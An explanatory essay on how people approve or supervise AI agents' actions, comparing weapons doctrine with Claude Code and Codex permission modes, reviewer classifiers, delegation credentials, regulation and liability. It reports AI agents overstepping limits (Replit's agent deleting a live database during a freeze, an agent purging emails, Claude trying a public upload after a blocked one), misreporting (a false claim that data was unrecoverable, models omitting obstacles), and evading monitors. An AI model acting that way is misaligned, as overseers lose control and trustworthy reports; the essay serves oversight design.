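Nobody can undo a missile strike, but many storage services keep deleted files for a while. Suppose this company's service keeps them for 30 days. The agent still commits when it issues the delete command, but the administrator then has 30 days to veto the deletion by restoring the files.

A month to restore deleted files helps only people who know the files were deleted. The administrator may not notice that the emergency backup is gone until it is needed. The conditions for a real approval also apply to this veto, and information is the condition most likely to be missing. Sending each owner a list of their deleted files would help more than extending the period to 60 days.

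In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that low rate, a task of 100 calls would contain at least one irreversible call 55% of the time if such calls were spread evenly, which they surely aren't. Some harm to files also doesn't involve deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that once someone has read a leaked password, nobody can undo that.

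How work should be divided between a person and a machine depends partly on whether the machine's actions can be undone. It can be reasonable to let an agent cleaning up storage move doubtful files to the bin and have a person restore any that were needed, provided that the agent can't also empty the bin. It would be reckless to let a drone attack doubtful targets and review the mistakes later, because an attack can't be reversed.

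### Handing work to other agents

An agent can divide the 40,000 files among ten other agents, one for each department. Feng and colleagues allow for this by defining an agent's user as whoever issues the request, human or AI. The first agent is then the user of the other ten, so if one of them asks for approval, the request may go to the first agent rather than to a person. The administrator could truthfully report that the agents sought approval before each deletion, although no person approved any of them.

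Instructions can also get lost when one agent passes a task to another. Suppose the administrator said to delete unused files but to keep anything the lawyers might want. If the first agent passes on only "delete unused files in the sales folder", the second can delete a disputed contract while following its instructions. This can also happen within a single agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a safety director at Meta whose agent, OpenClaw, purged emails without approval. The director attributed this to the agent's summary of their conversation, which had dropped an instruction to wait for approval.

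Soldiers can also garble orders as they pass them down the chain of command, but each of them can query an order and later face an inquiry about it. With agents, only a record of every message can show where the exception for the lawyers disappeared. Responsibility then goes back to whoever set up the arrangement without making sure that each agent would pass on the limits along with the task.

### Levels of autonomy, from operator to observer

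Engineers have graded automation for decades, beginning with a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale for AI agents has five levels, and the user's role defines each of them:

| Level | User's role | How the storage task might go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The administrator goes through the folders, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share out the folders, and the administrator can take over the agent's part at any time |
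| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks what the company counts as unused |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own definition and turns to the administrator only for obstacles and consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the administrator can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions available to the agent. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. Patriot's two firing modes reflect a similar design choice.

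To make the levels enforceable, they propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Testers would first run the agent without user involvement, then add it step by step until the agent passed its tasks. The least involvement it needed would determine its level.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also uses this scale to rank the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter governance at higher levels. The level names can be confusing because "consultant" refers to the AI in another scale, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

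The scale is more informative than "in the loop", but like that phrase it describes a whole task rather than a particular decision. The user counts as an approver whether the agent asks before every deletion or asks only for a password. The step from level 3 to level 4 may matter more than the step from level 4 to level 5. At level 3 the administrator helps decide what "unused" means, and so takes part in identification, whereas at level 4 the administrator may get only a command to accept or refuse. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping at level 4, and they note that if an agent needs only a simple approval to produce a risky result, the risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent.

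### How much autonomy users grant

Most of this concerns how people could supervise agents. In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of what people actually do, drawing on two sources. Data from Claude Code let the researchers follow whole sessions. Data from the service other companies use to build on Claude covered many more uses, but the researchers could examine only individual tool calls. Claude classified the data, for example by judging whether a person was involved in a call.

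Researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation, and users also seem to have trusted the agent with more work.

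People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and it argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

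In the terms used for weapons, these users have switched from approving actions to being able to veto them. That may work well for someone who writes software, since they can test the result and usually restore the old version. But the interruption rate is weak evidence that the veto works. The rate may reflect the harder tasks that experienced users take on, as Anthropic acknowledges, and nobody has counted the turns in which users should have interrupted and didn't. A veto can also come too late. The developer who lost 48,218 files would have been losing about 470 a second, so an observer who took five seconds to react could not have saved the first 2,000.

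A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the business customers' tool calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement. The share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are hardest to spot. The figures come from one company, which sells agents, and cover a period that ended in early 2026.

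Anthropic has no reliable way to link its business customers' separate requests into one session, which limits any inquiry. If an agent built on Anthropic's service deleted the wrong contract, Anthropic could see the delete command but perhaps not the instruction that led to it. The company that built the agent would need its own log to show who had asked for what.

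## Permission frameworks for AI agents

An administrator who tells an agent to delete unused files can decide beforehand which actions the agent may take without review and which need a person's approval. Software enforces those choices at a permission gate, which allows an action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

### Rules and sandboxes

Before an action runs, the software around the agent compares it with a list of rules. For the storage clean-up, a company might write three rules and choose a default:

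| Proposed action | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List files and their dates | Allow | Runs without a prompt |
| Move a file to the bin | Ask | Waits for the administrator |
| Empty the bin | Deny | Never runs |
| Anything else | None | Depends on the default |

The default for actions the rules don't mention matters most, because agents choose methods that nobody anticipated. If the default is to refuse, an agent that finds a colleague's password in a file can't log in with it. If the default is to allow, the company can prevent the login only by anticipating it and writing a rule against it.

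Many permission rules match a command's wording, which may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine although the script can contain any code. A user who allows every command beginning with "python" therefore lets the agent do almost anything.

A sandbox limits what a running program can access, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can use the network. If a gate wrongly approves a deletion, the sandbox can still prevent it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses both a gate and a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy determines when it has to ask.

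### What each mode leaves to a person

Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both offer several modes, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's documentation describe in detail. In the storage clean-up, they leave the administrator with very different decisions:

| Mode | Claude Code | Codex | What the administrator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or read-only | Explores and writes a plan without editing files | Reads files and answers questions, and asks before doing more | What counts as unused, and whether to go ahead |
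| Ask each time | Asks before most edits, commands and network use | Asks before any command outside a trusted set | Whether to run each delete command |
| Pre-approved actions | Runs whatever matches an "allow" rule | Runs commands that begin in an approved way | Which kinds of command may run, before the agent has found any files |
| Sandbox | Optional limits on commands | Works freely in one folder, and asks before leaving it or using the network | Whether to let the agent reach the storage service |
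| Automatic review | A second model checks risky actions | A second agent checks requests to leave the sandbox | The instruction, and what to do about blocked actions |
| No checks | Skips almost all prompts | No sandbox and no prompts | The instruction, and whether to interrupt |

Only planning gives the administrator a real part in identification, because a plan can state how the agent defines "unused". When the agent asks before each command, the administrator takes part at the commitment stage, though one command may cover thousands of files. An administrator who approves types of commands in advance is in much the same position as someone who activates a weapon and leaves.

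The sandbox is poorly suited to this task. The 40,000 files are in the cloud, so Codex has to ask for network access before it can list them. If the administrator approves a script that contacts the storage service, the approval covers whatever the script does there.

Approving a plan can also delegate more than it seems to. When Claude Code presents a finished plan, the user can approve it and start in auto mode, where review is automatic. With one keystroke, the user accepts the agent's definition and delegates the commitment to delete each file.

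### A second model at the gate

Claude Code sessions used to start in a mode that asked the user about each action. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows actions that only read data and most edits in the working folder. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block the action.

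By default the classifier blocks mass deletion on cloud storage, so the clean-up would probably stop there. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "Delete the unused files" might not be enough, because it describes a type of file, just as "any armoured vehicle in the valley" describes a type of target. The classifier also blocks certain sweeping deletions if it can't work out which folder the command refers to, until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it into the command. This rule requires the object to be identified more strictly than the Pentagon does when an operator accepts a suggested target.

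It is difficult to decide what information the reviewing model should receive. When Claude Code sends the request itself, it removes the results of earlier tool calls so that hostile text in a file can't manipulate the classifier. But this also withholds useful information, such as evidence that a neglected folder holds the company's only backup. The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives tool results and can look things up, which gives it more information but also exposes it to more hostile text.

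Both systems stop an agent whose actions are repeatedly blocked. Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Such limits are needed because agents look for another way when a permission gate blocks them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that this is often useful but feels like overreach if the user objected to the aim and not just the method. An agent can also exceed its task without violating any permission. In one case at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Whenever Codex's reviewer denies an action, it also instructs the agent not to pursue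 the same outcome by a workaround.

Auto mode has a drawback at the identification stage because, according to Anthropic, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude still asks if the user's prompt explicitly relies on such questions. An administrator who wants the agent to ask what "unused" means should say so in the prompt or start with a plan.

Limits that a user states in conversation are also less reliable than they seem. If the user types "don't delete anything until I've checked", the classifier treats this as a reason to block deletions. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so the block can disappear if a summary of the conversation omits the instruction. A Meta director's agent purged emails after losing an instruction this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

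### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through without reading. As with an officer's low refusal rate, the figure could also mean that most requests were harmless.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the actions sent to it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three. Because the reviewer is automated, its high approval rate is not evidence of fatigue.

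Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share of testers who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

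Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode's classifier would have stopped 943 commands, little better than the 937 the classifier would have stopped alone. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with real files to lose, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because customers get more use out of an agent that doesn't stop. Even so, a person who refuses one planted danger in seven is a weak safeguard, and real stakes would have to make people much more careful to change that.

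The evidence from actual use is less conclusive. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work they were doing.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the result gives little support to the idea that warnings alone make people careful.

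Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 reports of harm. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effects, and some involved both.

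Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of the prompts for single actions. Some of the rejected plans were surely safe but not what the user wanted. But a plan also gives the user something to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of edits provide the most information. An administrator who reads "I will delete everything that nobody has opened for a year" can tell that the legal archive is in danger, which would not be clear from the delete command for file 11,306.

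Automatic review has its own weaknesses. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of made-up cases in which an agent went too far, such as by irreversibly deleting data. It doesn't review actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. Anthropic reduced its classifier's miss rate on attacks by the testing company Apollo Research from 12% to 7%, but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

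Rules written in advance avoid approval fatigue and reliance on a fallible reviewer, but they can go out of date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission granted earlier may not fit a later context. A rule that lets an agent delete old drafts is sensible until a lawsuit makes one of those drafts evidence.

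### Credentials that record who delegated what

A gate protects the company that runs it. The storage service, which may belong to another company, receives only a delete command from the administrator's account, and the command doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes credentials that would show which it was. The credentials build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service through another or allow an app to read their calendar.

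The proposal uses three tokens, which are small digital documents that a service can check for forgery:

- The user's ID token identifies the administrator.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the administrator signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

For the clean-up, the administrator might sign a delegation token that lets the agent move files in the sales folder to the bin until six o'clock. The storage service would check the signature, the folder and the time before carrying out each command, and would refuse a command to empty the bin. The commander's 14:10 order similarly set an area, a time limit and a type of target. But the storage service, which the agent doesn't control, enforces the token's limits.

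South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. Software can't reliably enforce a task limit such as "tidy up old files" because the words are open to interpretation. Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit such as "no access to the legal folder", even if someone has tricked the agent. They propose that an AI model translate the user's plain-language wishes into resource limits, which the user would then check. The user might miss a translation error, just as someone approving individual commands might miss a bad one, but would check the rules once instead of reviewing every command.

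Credentials can also limit the authority one agent passes to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that delegation be explicit and limited to particular resources, operations and times, because agents otherwise inherit broad authority they can reuse for other tasks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens that each holder can narrow but not widen. If the first agent's token excludes the legal folder, no agent further down the chain can open it. The tokens can't preserve an instruction to keep "anything the lawyers might want", because nobody has turned it into a list of folders.

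The most precise credentials come from online payments. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's consent as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction. The storage service could likewise refuse to delete any file that isn't on a list the administrator has signed. It would enforce that list even if the administrator had signed it without reading it.

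### Singapore, NIST and Article 14

Governments have begun to say how companies should use AI agents. At Davos in January 2026, Singapore launched what it calls the first comprehensive guide for businesses on using agents, according to MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

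IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in deciding how to do it. Under the framework, companies should limit both upfront. They should also name who is responsible for what, both inside the company and among its suppliers, and require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions.

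IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent. It therefore asks companies to audit the people who approve actions, and suggests tracking how often these approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times would show if an administrator approved 300 deletions in a minute. The framework is guidance, so companies aren't legally required to follow it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents in companies. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to tie an agent's identity to a person's when a human has to approve something, how to keep logs that nobody can alter, and how to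 give an agent only the access it needs if nobody can predict what it will do. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's work isn't binding but often influences regulators' expectations and purchasing standards.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rule on human oversight doesn't apply yet. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, companies that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover most of what an approver needs, but they don't include a minimum time for review.

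Article 14 is stricter than either set of weapons rules when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This reserves identification for people, whereas DoD Directive 3000.09 lets software identify a target as long as an operator selects it.

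The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, many agents will fall outside them. The Act treats a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, in areas such as hiring and credit, or because it is part of a regulated product. An agent that tidies up a company's files would normally not be covered, no matter how many files it can delete. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

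### Who answers for the damage

If a company's agent stays within its permissions but deletes a contract that a customer needed, the customer could blame the administrator who gave the instruction, the company that deployed the agent or the developer that built it.

An early case suggests that a company is accountable for what its chatbot says. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. As South and colleagues recount, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said, as if the chatbot were separate from the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt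 about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal's Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But its reasoning extends easily to an agent that takes actions, because a company that gives its customers a machine to use is better placed than they are to check it. The tribunal did not need to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

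The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, leads to a similar result. A representative's actions can bind a company if an outsider could reasonably believe that the representative had authority. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how this rule will apply to AI agents. Delegation tokens would reduce the uncertainty by letting outsiders check an agent's authority. They might also weaken the claim of an outsider who saw that the agent had exceeded its scope and dealt with it anyway.

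California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and a court still has to work out which of the people involved was at fault.

Developers can't count on their customers to take all the blame either. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of software that employers use to screen candidates. A federal court in California let the case proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join. The court didn't find Workday liable in either decision, but in both it accepted that a company may be responsible for a function its customers delegate to its software.

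A revised European directive makes producers liable, without proof of fault, for defective software they put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers lost data only if nobody was using the data professionally, so the storage company would get nothing for its contracts.

The customer whose contract disappeared should usually hold the company that deployed the agent responsible. That company might have a claim against the developer if the agent ignored a deny rule or followed a redirected folder. The claim would be weaker if the administrator had typed "delete the unused files" and turned off every check. Anthropic's documentation warns users not to replace review of sensitive operations with auto mode, and a developer would surely cite such a warning in its defence.

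The administrator might still have to explain the instruction to an employer. If the company's only safeguard was a prompt that appeared 300 times a day, blaming the administrator for the 240th answer would be a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The testers' results make that defence easier to prove.

### The Replit database

An incident in July 2025 shows which safeguards would have worked. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but according to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

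Lemkin had already refused permission, but the freeze failed because it was only an instruction. A prompt before the deletion would have given Lemkin another chance to refuse, though after days of approving commands Lemkin might have missed it. A deny rule would have been better if it covered every way of deleting the data. A credential that gave the agent access only to a test copy would have been best, because the agent could not then have deleted the live records even if it misunderstood its instructions.

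Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan without letting the agent touch their code. Separating the databases is a limit on resources of the kind South and colleagues recommend, and the new mode resembles the planning modes of Claude Code and Codex.

IMDA's framework would have required human approval for the deletion if Replit had classified it as high-stakes or irreversible. NIST's project might have led Replit to give the agent narrower credentials. Article 14 would probably not have applied, because an application that stores business contacts isn't high-risk. Replit had built the agent, hosted the database and connected the two, so it had the best opportunity to prevent the loss. Lemkin could reasonably expect the agent to stop at least some actions when he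 told it to freeze.

The false message about restoring the data could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost the records even though a working copy existed.

### Reports that leave things out

Newer models can give an incomplete account of their work without saying anything false. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated office tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

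In the storage task, an agent could skip the few hundred locked files or remove the locks, and report "clean-up complete" either way. The administrator can't tell from the report which it did, so anyone investigating needs a record that the agent didn't write.

Coding agents can record how each action was approved. According to OpenAI, Codex's monitoring logs each approved or denied action, its result, and whether the decision came from the user or from the settings. Armed forces should record the same for every strike. But the monitoring is off by default, and it omits the text of the user's instructions unless someone changes a second setting. An investigator might therefore see that the user approved a deletion but not what the user had asked for. Claude Code's classifier protects the record of past sessions by blocking the agent from writing to the files that store it.

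None of these logs shows whether a person understood what they approved.

### Better limits, weaker supervision

Agent frameworks are ahead of weapons rules in setting limits. The ICRC still has to persuade states to restrict an autonomous weapon's area, duration and targets. A company can write such restrictions into an agent's credential in a few minutes, and a server enforces them on every command. The company can also make the agent's deletions reversible, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

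Companies have also measured human approval more openly than armed forces have. Anthropic published a figure that reflects badly on a safeguard it had relied on for its own product, while no army has released the share of planted false targets that its officers catch. Anthropic's figure doesn't necessarily apply to officers, who have more training and far more at stake, but it shows that such a test is possible.

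The agent frameworks are weaker on which decision a person must make. The directive at least requires an operator to select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. Claude Code and Codex let users choose how much to decide, and a user can choose to decide nothing after the first instruction. IMDA sets no penalty for leaving out its approval points. Deciding what "unused" means is the nearest equivalent to the judgment that the ICRC demands before activation, but none of the frameworks requires the administrator to do so before the agent starts deleting.

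AI agents are also subject to weaker outside supervision than autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that is substantially changed must go back to senior officials for two reviews, unless it is exempt. Anthropic changed the default for a large group of users a week after announcing the change, based on tests it ran or commissioned. The change may well have made those users safer, but Anthropic sold the agent and also decided, without needing outside approval, how much a person would supervise it.
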